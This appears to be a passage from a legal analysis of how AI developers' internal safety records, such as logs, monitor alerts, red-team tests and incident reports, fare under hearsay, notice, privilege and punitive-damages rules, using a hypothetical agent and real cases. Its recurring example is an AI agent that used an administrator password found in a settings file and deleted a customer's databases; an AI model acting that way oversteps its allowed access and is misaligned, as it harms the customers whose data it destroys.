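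The reason for this rule is sound, even though it seems unfair to companies. The hearsay rule protects a party's chance to cross-examine, and a company doesn't need to cross-examine itself because it can call its own employees to explain what they meant. Likewise, if a Lindmoor employee told the agent that everything in the database was test data, Corvane can use that message against Lindmoor.

The disadvantage is also smaller than it first appears. If Lindmoor shows the jury one message from a thread, Rule 106 lets Corvane introduce other parts that the jury should in fairness consider with it, even if they are hearsay. Corvane can also offer a document for a purpose other than proving its contents true. For example, it could use the March test results to show that it had run tests and had reason to trust the agent, but not to prove that the agent was safe. The problem may hardly arise outside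 the United States. In England, the Civil Evidence Act 1995 makes hearsay admissible in civil cases, and the judge decides how much weight to give it.

In an American court, routine records can help a developer defend itself in ways that occasional notes cannot. The developer can use its automatic logs as freely as the plaintiff can, and it can usually use forms that its staff routinely fill in. But it may be unable to use a reassuring email, even though the plaintiff can use an alarming one. Keeping fewer records would not solve this problem, because the developer would lose its best evidence and the plaintiff might still have the emails.

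### Who can use Corvane's records

The table applies these rules to four of Corvane's records, assuming that each side wants to prove that the contents are true.

| Record | If Lindmoor offers it | If Corvane offers it |
|---|---|---|
| Action log, 19 May | Not hearsay. Corvane produced the file, which helps to authenticate it. | Not hearsay. An engineer can certify it under Rule 902(13). |
| Monitor alert, 6 April, with the reviewer's note | The alert is not hearsay. The note comes in under Rule 801(d)(2). | The alert is not hearsay. The note needs Rule 803(6), which should cover it if reviewers annotate every alert. |
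| Engineer's chat message, April | Admissible under Rule 801(d)(2). | Probably fits no exception. |
| Investigation report, June | Admissible under Rule 801(d)(2), unless privilege or work product protects it. | Needs Rule 803(6), and *Palmer* may defeat it. |

Corvane would want some of this evidence too. The action log shows that the agent found an administrator's password in a settings file, which Corvane could use to argue that Lindmoor was careless with its passwords. If the June report makes the same criticism, Corvane may not be able to show that page to the jury, but it can use the log to prove where the password was and have an engineer testify about the danger.

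Corvane has no such substitute for the chat thread. Lindmoor can show the jury the engineer's suggestion and the product manager's reply as written. If the manager had a better reason for postponing the confirmation step than customer annoyance but never wrote it down, the manager will probably have to testify to it and explain under cross-examination why it isn't in the thread.

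## Knowledge, notice and recorded warnings

Lindmoor wants the jury to read the chat thread because it shows that Corvane knew its agent was dangerous before 19 May. Lawyers call such knowledge notice. Internal safety records hurt a developer mainly by proving notice, so the harm they do depends on what kind of knowledge a plaintiff has to prove and what else could prove it.

### Actual knowledge, constructive knowledge and wilful blindness

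Actual knowledge means somebody was aware of the danger. The reviewer who closed the April alert had actual knowledge, and courts generally attribute to a company what its employees learn in the course of their work. The reviewer's label, "known issue", makes things worse for Corvane because it suggests that people there knew about the deletions before April.

Constructive knowledge is what a company should have known, whether or not anyone there did. If Corvane had skipped the February tests, Lindmoor could argue that a careful developer would have run them and seen the deletions. A company would probably also have constructive knowledge of what an unopened alert reported. It's unclear whether a company "knows" something that only its software has detected, but a jury could easily find that someone should have read the alert.

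A company that deliberately avoids finding out is wilfully blind, and courts can treat it as if it had known. In the leading US decision, *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a Hong Kong manufacturer called Pentalpha had copied a deep fryer made by the French company SEB. Pentalpha bought its sample in Hong Kong, so the fryer carried no US patent markings, and it hired a lawyer to look for patents without mentioning the copying. The lawyer missed SEB's patent, and Pentalpha later argued that it hadn't known of one. According to the opinion on FindLaw, a defendant is wilfully blind if it believes there is a high probability that a fact exists and takes deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. The Supreme Court held that a jury could find both in Pentalpha's case.

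The Court rejected a looser test, under which ignoring a known risk would have been enough. It had never before applied wilful blindness, a criminal-law doctrine, to a civil patent case, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* (2011). How far the doctrine applies in injury suits is uncertain. Ardley isn't wilfully blind just because it runs no monitor. Somebody there would have to believe that the agent was probably wiping databases and then take steps to avoid confirming it. A Corvane manager who read the April alert and told the engineers to stop scanning for deletions would come much closer to wilful blindness.

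### What a plaintiff has to prove

Constructive knowledge is enough for negligence, but actual knowledge makes the plaintiff's job easier because no expert has to testify about what a careful developer would have discovered.

The same is broadly true of failure to warn, the claim that a company didn't tell users about a danger. Most states that apply strict liability to warnings still require that the danger was knowable when the company sold the product. Corvane knew about the February deletions and told none of its customers.

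Punitive damages, which courts award to punish a defendant and deter others, require much more. In California the plaintiff must now prove malice, oppression or fraud by clear and convincing evidence. Malice includes a wilful and conscious disregard of other people's safety. A senior decision-maker must also be responsible for the misconduct. Constructive knowledge doesn't meet that standard, although wilful blindness might. Lindmoor couldn't normally get punitive damages for breach of contract, so the standard matters more to people whom an AI system has physically injured.

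### The duty to test

Ignorance is a poor defence to negligence, partly because manufacturers must test what they sell. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a federal appeals court upheld a verdict against makers of asbestos insulation. It held them to the knowledge of an expert in their field and required testing in proportion to the danger. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a company's tugs lost their barges in a storm. The court held the company liable because the tugs had no working radios, which would have let their captains hear the weather forecast, even though most of the industry didn't supply radios either.

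The duty has limits, because the plaintiff usually has to show that reasonable testing would have revealed the danger. That can be hard if an AI agent rarely misbehaves. Corvane's agent deleted unrelated tables in 3 of 200 runs, or 1.5%. If that was its true rate, a developer that ran only 20 tests would have a 74% chance of seeing no deletions. Each side's experts would have to argue about how many runs were reasonable.

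Ignorance is a better defence to punitive damages than to a negligence claim. A developer that should have tested its agent and didn't may only have been careless. If the developer ran the test, saw the agent delete data and released it anyway, the developer's files contain evidence of conscious disregard of the risk. A developer that doesn't intend to act on bad results therefore has a legal reason not to run the test.

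### What Ford's records proved

The best-known American case on recorded knowledge is *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.*, which the California Court of Appeal decided in 1981. In May 1972 a six-month-old Ford Pinto stalled on a California freeway, and another car hit it from behind at about 30 miles per hour. The Pinto burst into flames. The driver, Lilly Gray, died a few days later, and her passenger, 13-year-old Richard Grimshaw, suffered severe burns over his whole body.

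Ford had crash-tested Pinto prototypes and two production cars. At 21 miles per hour, the impact punctured the fuel tank. Tests on modified cars showed that the tank could survive if Ford put a rubber bladder inside it or strengthened the rear of the car. One set of changes, costing $15.30 per car, would have protected the tank in a collision at 34 to 38 miles per hour. Ford sold the car without making any changes.

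The test records proved that the tank was dangerous and that Ford had ways to fix it, but they could not show who had decided against the fixes or why. To prove that, the plaintiffs relied mainly on Harley Copp, a former executive who had run Ford's crash tests. Copp testified that top management knew the results and left out the fixes to save money. He also recalled conversations in which two engineers worried about the tank and complained that management wouldn't change the design if it cost anything. Copp's successor admitted that the results had gone up the chain of command. The plaintiffs also had a report, discussed at a management meeting in April 1971, that set out what Ford would save by deferring the fixes.

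The appeals court discussed two internal reports as evidence of what Ford's management knew. People often remember the case for a different document, in which Ford priced a human life at about $200,000. Ford prepared it for regulators, and it concerned fires after rollovers.

The jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages. The trial judge cut the punitive award to $3.5 million, and the appeals court upheld the reduced amount, finding substantial evidence of "conscious disregard" for the probability of injury.

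Ford argued that almost every product could be safer, so a plaintiff could describe nearly any design decision as a conscious disregard of some possible harm. The court agreed that the test is whether injury was probable, not merely possible, but it found that the looser wording in the jury instructions had made no difference. A developer therefore does not prove its own malice just by publishing a long list of its model's known flaws. It is at much greater risk of a malice finding if its own tests show that a particular flaw will probably injure someone and it releases the model unchanged.

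*Grimshaw* also shows that writing less may not keep a firm out of trouble. Without the reports, the plaintiffs would still have had Copp's testimony, and they could have run their own crash test on a Pinto.

### The Meta verdicts

In March 2026 two juries found against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, within two days. A jury in Santa Fe ordered it to pay New Mexico $375 million in penalties for endangering children. In Los Angeles a jury awarded $6 million to a young woman, K.G.M., who said she had become hooked on Instagram and YouTube as a child. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Verdicts against Meta, YouTube reshape legal protections for Big Tech* (2026) reports that the Los Angeles jurors voted 10–2 that Meta and YouTube both knew their designs were dangerous and failed to warn users.

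K.G.M.'s lawyers said that evidence of what the companies knew had swayed the jury. That evidence could prove notice, but not that Instagram and YouTube had caused K.G.M.'s anxiety and depression. The companies disputed causation, and experts have no agreed definition of social media addiction. Her lawyers needed evidence about her own life to persuade the jury of causation.

New Mexico relied partly on undercover work by state investigators, who argued that predators were using Meta's platforms to find children. The state could have gathered this evidence even if Meta had never studied the problem. But the state also accused Meta of concealment, and Law360's *Meta Owes Another $567M To Address Harm To NM Kids* describes the verdict as a finding that Meta hid the full scope of the mental health harms its apps caused. A plaintiff who alleges concealment has to show what the company knew, and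 so needs evidence from inside the company.

Meta and YouTube immediately said that they would appeal. In August a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay another $567 million for measures to protect young users. Carter (2026), in *Social Media's Courtroom Losses May Not Last*, doubts that the March verdicts will survive, and Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, told the Inquirer that courts might reduce them or throw them out. Appeals like these often take more than a year, so the amounts are provisional.

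The awards are separate from the $25 billion that a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay in October for deceiving Facebook users about privacy and content moderation (ABC News, 2026, *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*). The jury in that case had found 43,899,720 wilful violations of a consumer-protection law, each carrying a penalty of up to $5,000 (Hendricks, 2026, *'No corporation is too powerful'*). The maximum was about $219 billion before the judge reduced it. An AI developer with hundreds of millions of users would face penalties calculated the same way if a state proved that it had knowingly misled them.

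### Tumbler Ridge

The suits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting raise the question of notice more directly than any other AI case so far, but are at a much earlier stage than the cases against Ford and Meta. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in the town, including five children at its school, and then killed herself. About two dozen others were injured. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account the previous June.

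The family of Maya Gebala, a 12-year-old who survived three gunshots in the Tumbler Ridge shooting, sued OpenAI in British Columbia in March. In April the families of seven people killed or injured in the shooting, including Gebala, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman, alleging that they failed to notify the police and aided and abetted the attack. On 2 September students, teachers and a principal who had been at the school filed another 30 complaints in federal court in San Francisco. The table separates what OpenAI accepts from what the plaintiffs allege. It draws on OPB, Courthouse News' *Family claims OpenAI ignored warning signs ahead of Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* and Associated Press' *OpenAI sued by parents of girl critically wounded in Canada school shooting* (2026).

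| Claim | Where it stands |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's software flagged the account in June 2025, and people reviewed it. | OpenAI agrees. |
| OpenAI banned the account but did not alert the police. | OpenAI agrees, and says it considered alerting them. |
| The user opened a second account and went on using ChatGPT. | OpenAI agrees, but says it learned of the account only after the shooting. |
| About a dozen employees saw an imminent risk and suggested contacting the police. | The March suit alleges this. |
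| OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat to real people and recommended alerting the police. | The plaintiffs in the later suits allege this. |
| The global affairs team, led by Chris Lehane, overruled the investigators, and Altman approved the decision. | The September complaints allege this. OpenAI denies that Lehane was involved. |

One of the September complaints makes the allegation about Lehane "on information and belief", which means the plaintiff thinks it is true but doesn't claim first-hand knowledge. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called the allegation "absolutely false" and said political and public relations factors played no part. He added that the investigators report to him. The statement quoted by OPB doesn't address whether the investigators recommended calling the police. OpenAI says it considered calling them, so somebody presumably raised the idea,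 but that doesn't establish how many people supported it or how strongly.

Altman has apologised to the town for not alerting the police, but that doesn't settle whether OpenAI had a legal duty to do so. Even if the plaintiffs prove every allegation about the staff's recommendation, they still have to show that the law required OpenAI to act on it and that a call in June 2025 would probably have prevented the shooting eight months later.

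### If nobody had been monitoring

If the same person had used a chatbot from a developer that never scanned its users' conversations, that developer would have had no alert, no review and no recommendation to overrule. The plaintiffs would have to argue that it should have been monitoring those conversations.

*The T.J. Hooper* gives them some support, because a monitor, like a radio, can warn of danger in time. OpenAI's system would also help, since it shows that monitoring is practical. But American courts are reluctant to hold anyone responsible for failing to prevent a stranger's crime. The best-known exception is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), in which California's Supreme Court held that a therapist may have to protect a person whom a patient threatens. A therapist has a close professional relationship with the patient, and it's far from settled whether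 a chatbot company has anything similar with its users. A court would find it even harder to recognize such a duty if the company had never seen the threat.

The aiding-and-abetting claim would probably fail, because it generally requires knowledge of the wrong that the defendant assisted. Two other claims would survive because they don't depend on the June alert. The March suit alleges that OpenAI designed its GPT-4o model in ways that made users psychologically dependent and that it didn't properly check their ages.

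A developer with no monitor would have been in a better legal position than OpenAI, at least on the claims about failing to call the police. This is bad for safety, because that developer also couldn't have banned the account or warned anyone. Its legal advantage should shrink as similar cases accumulate and competitors adopt monitoring, because it becomes harder to argue that a careful company wouldn't have monitored accounts.

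### Do jurors punish a company for studying a danger?

Viscusi, an economist, suspected that jurors punish companies for weighing risks against costs at all. In a 1999 case over burns in a Chevrolet, a Los Angeles jury awarded $4.8 billion in punitive damages against General Motors, and a judge later cut the award to about $1.1 billion. The plaintiffs had used a 1973 memo in which an engineer valued each death at $200,000 and estimated that preventing fuel fires was worth about $2.20 per new car. *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* (Viscusi, 2015) recounts that lawyers had used the same analysis in an earlier trial over a GM truck, after which jurors kept telling an interviewer that "they knew", referring to GM.

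Viscusi tested the idea in *Corporate Risk Analysis* (2000) by surveying 489 people eligible for jury service. Each read one version of a story about a carmaker that could have prevented ten expected deaths by changing an electrical system, at $400 per vehicle or $40 million in total. The company chose not to. Participants learned that the court had awarded $800,000 in compensation and that the company had since changed the design for future cars. They then decided whether to add punitive damages, and how much. Viscusi later ran a follow-up with 206 people.

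| What the company had done | Share favouring punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No analysis. It thought any risk was insignificant. | 85% | $1 million |
| An analysis that valued each life at $800,000 | About the same | $3.5 million |
| An analysis that valued each life at $3 million, the figure federal regulators used | No lower | $10 million |
| An engineer's analysis that the company said it had never used (sequel) | 89% | $3 million |

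A more careful analysis thus led to a larger award. Viscusi argues that the $3 million figure became an anchor, a number that participants felt they had to exceed to change the company's behaviour. The sequel, *Punitive Damages*, offers defendants some hope because Viscusi reports there that the size of the awards depended on how the company presented its analysis.

Other scholars accepted the basic finding but questioned what it meant. Viscusi had suggested that participants judged the company with hindsight. In *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, MacCoun pointed out that everyone in the experiment knew about the accident, so hindsight alone can't explain why the awards differed. Participants may have thought it worse to leave a defect in place after calculating the cost of a life. MacCoun also warned that such experiments can show that a bias exists but not how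 large it would be at a real trial.

*Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?* (Feigenson, 2003) made a similar point about values. It reviewed a book that collected this research, part of which ExxonMobil had funded. In another of the book's experiments, an airline declined a $2,000 repair that would have prevented $1,500 in expected losses. About 84% of ordinary participants favoured punitive damages, but so did roughly 30% of about 90 judges. Feigenson took this as a sign that people who punish such a company may be applying a reasonable standard other than economic efficiency.

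The experiments also make punitive damages look much more common than they are. Real juries awarded them in 8.6% of the product liability cases that plaintiffs won, according to a study of 74 counties that Feigenson cites. Participants in Viscusi's survey also answered alone, whereas jurors deliberate. But deliberation may not help defendants, since other experiments in the book found that it raised awards.

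For an AI developer, the most important limitation of Viscusi's study is that the carmaker left the defect in place in every version of the story. Viscusi compared a company that hardly studied a danger with companies that studied it and didn't fix it. The results are a good reason not to write down a price for a human life, but they don't show how jurors would treat a company that found a danger and fixed it before anyone died. Even when the company had done no analysis, 85% of participants wanted to punish it.

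### When a record of a danger helps its author

A record helps a company most when the company acted on it before anyone was hurt. Suppose Corvane had added the confirmation step on 20 April, and a Lindmoor employee had clicked through it without reading on 19 May. The April alert would show that the monitor worked, and the chat thread would show that an engineer's suggestion led to a change within two weeks. The hearsay rule would allow Corvane to offer both to prove that it had received a warning and responded. Lindmoor might still argue that the confirmation step was badly designed, but it would have trouble claiming that Corvane had ignored the danger.

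The response doesn't have to be a complete fix. Corvane could have warned its customers in April, or stopped the agent from using administrator passwords while the engineers worked on a better solution. Unlike a carmaker, which has to recall vehicles one at a time, Corvane can update its agent for every customer overnight, so a jury would not readily excuse a delay until the autumn.

Corvane should also record that it checked the fix. The Court of Appeal noted in *Grimshaw* that engineers at the time were expected to redesign and retest a car that failed the fuel-tank test. If Corvane repeated its 200 runs and saw no deletions, it could tell the jury that the chance of that result at the old failure rate was only about 5%.

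A record of a decision not to act can also help, though it's riskier. Someone with enough authority must have considered the danger and had a reason that a jury could accept, such as evidence that injury was very unlikely or that the fix would cause other harm. The product manager's reason, that customers would find confirmation annoying, is a very bad one. If a reviewer at OpenAI wrote a note in June 2025 that carefully applied the company's threshold for referring users to the police, it may be OpenAI's best evidence in the Tumbler Ridge suits, whereas a note that discussed bad publicity instead would be the best evidence for the plaintiffs.

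## Privilege and protected safety reviews

The plaintiffs might never see such a note if the reviewer wrote it to get a lawyer's advice. A company can withhold a privileged document from discovery no matter how relevant it is. A developer's two main grounds for withholding documents this way are attorney-client privilege and work product, and both fit ordinary safety work badly.

### What the two protections cover

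Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to get or give legal advice. Its rationale is that clients who fear disclosure will tell their lawyers less and get worse advice. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court applied the privilege to questionnaires in which a drug company's managers told its lawyers about payments to foreign officials. The privilege also covers communications with a technical expert whom a lawyer needs in order to advise the client.

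Work product protection covers documents that a party or its representatives prepare because they expect litigation. The other side can get such a document if it has a substantial need for it and can't get the equivalent elsewhere without undue hardship. But judges very rarely make lawyers reveal their opinions and strategy.

A company can lose these protections by sharing a document. Showing privileged advice to an outsider usually waives the privilege, whereas work-product protection normally survives unless the document reaches an adversary. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) notes that courts disagree about whether a company that gives a document to a regulator can still withhold it from private plaintiffs. A developer that gives a regulator its incident review therefore risks having to give it to victims' lawyers as well.

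Neither protection covers the underlying facts. In *Upjohn*, the government couldn't obtain the questionnaires, but it could question the managers who had filled them in. If Corvane's product manager tells a company lawyer about the April alert, Lindmoor can't demand an account of that conversation, but it can ask the manager about the alert under oath and demand the alert itself. Corvane can't make an existing log or chat thread privileged by forwarding it to a lawyer.

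### Reviews with two purposes

Most safety reviews help engineers fix a product and lawyers defend it. For attorney-client privilege, the Ninth Circuit asks whether legal advice was the primary purpose of the communication, while the D.C. Circuit asks only whether it was one of the significant purposes. The Supreme Court took a case on this question but dismissed it in January 2023 without deciding it. For work-product protection, many federal courts ask whether the company created the document because it expected litigation, and whether it would have created something similar anyway.

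Red-teaming before a release usually fails both tests. Corvane had no dispute with anyone when it red-teamed its agent in February, so it could hardly have been preparing for a lawsuit. It did the work because developers test their products, and asking a lawyer to commission it wouldn't have changed that.

Courts have already dealt with the same tactic in cybersecurity cases. Premera Blue Cross, a health insurer, suffered a data breach in 2015 and tried to withhold security audits from the previous two years. The judge held that the audits were normal business functions and that putting lawyers in charge of them didn't change that. Arby's, a restaurant chain, had more success withholding a consultant's work because its lawyer had hired the consultant solely to help assess whether the chain complied with payment-card security rules. Corvane's lawyers could similarly commission a few tests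 to help them advise on whether the agent complied with a particular statute, but they couldn't do this for the company's whole testing programme.

A party can also lose protection by using its tests as evidence. *Your AI Prompts Aren't 'Thinking'* (Cox and Dabdoub, 2026) describes a December 2025 ruling in *Concord v. Anthropic* about prompts that investigators had used to test an AI system for the lawsuit. The court treated the prompts as the most strongly protected kind of work product because they reflected lawyers' thinking. But one side planned to have witnesses testify about the results, so it had to produce every prompt and output those witnesses and the investigators had used, including failed attempts. If Corvane's lawyers ran the agent 1,000 times after the incident and told the jury about 200 clean runs, Lindmoor could demand the records of the other 800.

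### The Capital One report

A review after an incident has a better claim to protection, because by then a lawsuit may be likely. The best-known case to test that claim arose from a data breach at Capital One, an American bank.

Capital One had kept the cybersecurity firm Mandiant under contract since 2015. Under an agreement from January 2019, Mandiant would investigate any breach and write a report. In July 2019 the bank confirmed a breach that exposed the data of about 100 million customers. It hired the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton, and the three firms signed a new agreement for the same services on the same payment terms. The main change was that Mandiant would take instructions from Debevoise and send it the report.

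In 2020, Judge Anthony Trenga of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia ordered Capital One to give its customers' lawyers Mandiant's report on the bank's data breach (*In re Capital One Consumer Data Security Breach Litigation*). He accepted that lawsuits were likely when Mandiant began work. But Capital One had to show that the report would have been substantially different if it hadn't expected lawsuits, and it couldn't, because it had already contracted for the same investigation. The bank had paid Mandiant's retainer out of a fund for "business critical" expenses. It had also sent the report to about 50 employees, its board, four regulators and its accountant, which suggested that it needed the report for reasons other than the lawsuit.

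Capital One objected that the ruling would push companies to hire unfamiliar investigators after an attack, or to stop keeping investigators on retainer. Trenga answered that they could use separate firms, teams or scopes of work. Target had similarly run one investigation for the payment-card companies and another for its lawyers after its 2013 breach, and a court protected the second. Trenga's answer is sound in law, but none of the lawyers whom Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed ran two investigations, mainly because of the cost.

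Corvane's June report looks even less like work product than Mandiant's. The company's own engineers wrote it, and they would have needed to know why the agent deleted a customer's data even if Lindmoor had never complained. If Corvane's trial lawyers hired an outside expert to criticise the report in preparation for the case, Corvane could probably withhold the expert's criticism but not the report.

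### Reports that nobody writes

To learn how these rules affect the investigations, Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed 69 people between 2020 and 2022, including breach lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers and regulators, for 30 to 60 minutes each. They took notes because early interviewees were uncomfortable with recordings, and later sent everyone a summary to check.

About half of the 23 lawyers told investigators, as standard practice, not to write a final report, and none always encouraged one. One lawyer said that about three-quarters of cases produced a written report before the Capital One ruling, and at most a quarter did afterwards. An investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases, because the report would have to "document all the screw ups".

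When lawyers did allow a report, they usually helped write it. One told investigators to use "no adjectives, no adverbs". The same lawyer kept recommendations out, fearing that a report would list nine fixes, the client would make only three, and a second breach would follow that one of the other six would have stopped. Some lawyers were more willing to ask for a report when an attack had succeeded despite the company's good security. The written record therefore leaves out many of the failures that engineers could learn most from.

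Several lawyers argued that investigators could give their advice orally. Investigators replied that oral advice can be lost when staff leave, that lawyers garble technical advice when they pass it on, and that it is impractical to read out a list of 7,000 internet addresses for a company to block. They also said technical staff found it harder to get money for improvements without a document to show their managers.

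Interviews like these can't show how common a practice is across the industry or prove that the court rulings caused it. Schwarcz and colleagues also suspect that some lawyers exaggerate the danger of lawsuits, since most breaches never lead to one and the fear of litigation keeps lawyers in charge of the response. If they are right, the finding is more worrying for AI developers, because companies may give up useful reports even when the legal risk is small.

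The threat of lawsuits had much less effect on testing before a breach, although companies can rarely withhold the results from plaintiffs. Lawyers sometimes softened the wording of reports, and one told a security firm to leave an alarming assessment in draft. Still, most interviewees thought that companies would keep testing because preventing a breach was worth far more than avoiding a bad document. If AI developers reason in the same way, lawsuits threaten their incident reviews more than their red-teaming.

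### Meta's lawyers and its researchers

Lawyers at Meta became involved earlier, while employees were still planning research and preparing to present it. The disputes that followed concern the crime-fraud exception, which removes attorney-client privilege when a client uses a lawyer's advice to further a crime or fraud.

In October 2025, Judge Yvonne Williams of the D.C. Superior Court ruled in *District of Columbia v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* that Meta could not withhold four sets of messages between its researchers. The messages were written between November 2022 and July 2023, when Meta already faced lawsuits over teenagers' mental health. In two sets, researchers passed on lawyers' advice to remove findings about teenagers' vulnerability because government investigators might use them. In another, researchers discussed lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers.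 The fourth was about a presentation to executives.

Williams found probable cause to believe that Meta had used the advice to obscure its liability, but she did not decide whether it had. Meta disagreed with the ruling and said that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*.

Two California courts reviewed the same messages in January 2026 and found that the exception did not apply. A federal magistrate judge reasoned that nobody had destroyed evidence because Meta still had the earlier versions of the documents. He ordered Meta to produce those versions, which would let the plaintiffs compare them and see every change. Berman (2026), in *An Attorney-Client Communication Advising Spoliation is Not Privileged*, adds that the judge left the plaintiffs free to try again if the earlier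 versions turned out not to exist.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice's *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026) defends Meta's position on behalf of business groups. It argues that companies routinely ask lawyers how to reduce legal risk, and that lawyers routinely tell employees not to present a guess as the company's conclusion. If advice counts as misconduct merely because it makes a case harder to prove, hardly any advice of this kind is safe. This is a strong objection to Williams's broad wording, but a less convincing defence of removing accurate findings, which the messages appear to describe. MLex's *DC Court of Appeals denies Meta petition to keep documents confidential* (2026) reports that the District's highest court refused in July to overturn her order, but only because the record did not "clearly and indisputably" rule out her conclusion.

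A jury saw the fourth set of messages in August 2026, at the federal trial in Oakland of a case that 29 states had brought against Meta. During the trial, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers overruled the magistrate's earlier decisions and held that the lawyers had been giving business advice, which isn't privileged. According to MLex (2026), the messages show Instagram employees reacting in July 2023 as at least six lawyers edited their slides for Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram. The lawyers removed figures showing that teenagers saw content about eating disorders at 2.5 times the adult rate. They also changed "worried" to "care deeply" in a statement about how teenagers and parents felt about social media. One employee guessed that the lawyers didn't want "a paper trail" leading to executives who might have to testify.

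Mosseri told the jury, "This is all news to me," and said that legal review was meant to give executives the best possible information. Francesco Fogu, the design director who had worked on the slides, testified that when material was cut from the beginning of the deck, his team moved it to a later part. He also said that the meeting led Meta to create Teen Accounts, a set of protections it launched in 2024. If the figures reached Mosseri, the editing did much less damage than the messages imply. The surviving versions of the deck should show whether the figures were still in it.

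Keeping every draft prevents spoliation, but it doesn't ensure that executives learn what the researchers found. California's law of punitive damages gives lawyers a reason to keep findings from executives, because a plaintiff must tie the misconduct to a senior decision-maker. A lawyer at Corvane could therefore take the 1.5% failure rate in the February tests out of a presentation to the chief executive. Corvane would still have the original slides, but the person with the authority to delay the release wouldn't have seen the number.

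### When the adviser is an AI model

Employees can now ask an AI model about an incident before they ask a lawyer. In early 2026, three federal courts considered whether a person's exchanges with an AI model can qualify for protection.

Bradley Heppner, an executive whom prosecutors accused of a $150 million fraud, used Anthropic's Claude to work through the facts and law of his case. He entered information from his lawyers and later sent them the results. In *United States v. Heppner*, Rakoff (2026) held that neither attorney-client privilege nor work-product protection covered the exchanges. Debevoise's *Judge Rakoff Issues Written Opinion that AI-Generated Documents Are Not Protected* (2026) explains that the exchanges weren't attorney-client communications because Claude is not an attorney. Rakoff also relied on the notice in Claude's privacy policy that what users typed was not confidential.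 Heppner's lawyers weakened the work-product claim by conceding that he had acted on his own initiative.

In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a Michigan court protected the ChatGPT exchanges of a woman who was suing her employer without a lawyer. Mondaq's *AI on Trial* quotes the court's reasoning that AI programs are "tools, not persons", so using one does not disclose anything to an adversary. A Colorado magistrate judge followed *Warner* in *Morgan v. V2X*, another case in which the plaintiff had no lawyer. According to Kirkland (2026), the plaintiff still had to say which AI tool he had used. The judge also barred both sides from putting confidential material into an AI tool unless its provider had agreed not to train on it or pass it on.

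These rulings conflict less than they seem to. Heppner was a criminal defendant with lawyers, while the other two litigants represented themselves in civil cases. A company can't represent itself in federal court, so Corvane couldn't rely on the fact that the litigants in *Warner* and *Morgan* had no lawyers. It could still cite the text of Rule 26(b)(3), which protects documents that a party prepares for litigation and doesn't require a lawyer to direct the work.

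None of this would protect the summary that Corvane asked a model to write on 20 May if the engineers only wanted to know what had happened. Corvane's position would be stronger if its lawyers had requested the summary for the defence. Running its own model would also avoid the objection about outside providers, but it wouldn't give the engineers' request a legal purpose.

### The self-critical analysis privilege

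Companies have also asked courts to protect candid reviews of their own failures, even when no lawyer was involved. This idea, known as the self-critical analysis privilege, goes back to *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital* (1970), in which a federal judge in Washington refused to make a hospital hand over the minutes of staff meetings about a patient's death. The judge reasoned that doctors would stop criticising one another if their words could be used in a malpractice suit.

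Most courts have rejected the privilege or confined it to narrow circumstances. In *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises* (1992), an injured sailor wanted the minutes of a ship's safety committee from before his accident. The Ninth Circuit held that even if the privilege existed, it would not cover routine safety reviews. It reasoned that companies have good reasons to carry out these reviews, above all to avoid accidents that lead to lawsuits, and rarely expect the results to stay confidential. Two years earlier, the Supreme Court had similarly refused to protect universities' tenure reviews from disclosure, and doubted that disclosure would make reviewers much less frank.

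The *Dowling* court's reasoning fits Corvane's February tests well. It is harder to apply to the June report, because a company that has already had an accident can no longer avoid a lawsuit over it by investigating. The interviews with breach lawyers suggest that some companies stop writing things down after an accident. Legislatures have protected certain reviews in medicine and aviation, but AI developers have no general protection of this kind.

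### Repairs after an accident

Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, if a company takes a step after an injury that would have made the injury less likely, the plaintiff can't use that step to prove negligence, a defect or the need for a warning. Without this rule, a company might hesitate to fix a dangerous product while a lawsuit was pending. If Corvane added a confirmation step in July, Lindmoor couldn't tell the jury that this proved the May version was defective.

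However, the rule has large gaps. It doesn't stop Lindmoor from learning about the repair in discovery, or from using it to contradict a witness who says no confirmation step was possible. It also doesn't cover a fix Corvane made in April, before Lindmoor's loss. Courts disagree about whether the rule applies to contract claims, and California's version does not apply to strict product liability.

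Post-incident reviews also mostly lack protection, because many courts distinguish between a repair and the investigation that led to it. After a helicopter crash, for example, a federal appeals court held in *Rocky Mountain Helicopters v. Bell Helicopters* (1986) that Rule 407 did not exclude the manufacturer's later stress test. The Ninth Circuit took a broader view that same year in *Maddox v. City of Los Angeles*, treating a police department's internal investigation as a remedial measure. In most courts, Corvane could keep its July update from the jury but not the page of the June report explaining why the agent needed it. A recommendation that Corvane rejected would have even less protection, because the company never acted on it.

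### Should safety reviews have their own privilege?

Schwarcz and colleagues propose a new cybersecurity privilege that would begin with an incident and apply whether or not lawyers were involved. It would cover messages among a company's own technical staff, and the company could share its findings with insurers and regulators without losing the privilege. They would let plaintiffs obtain security tests run before the incident, because they found little evidence that lawsuits discourage companies from running them. They also suggest a rule like Rule 407 for changes made after a breach. In exchange, companies would have to disclose standard facts about serious incidents, and might have to preserve logs and other technical evidence for plaintiffs.

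The main argument for such a privilege is that victims may lose less than they appear to. A court can't order a company to produce a report that its lawyers told investigators not to write. If protection led the company to write the report and fix the problem, later customers would be safer, and the current victim could still use the logs.

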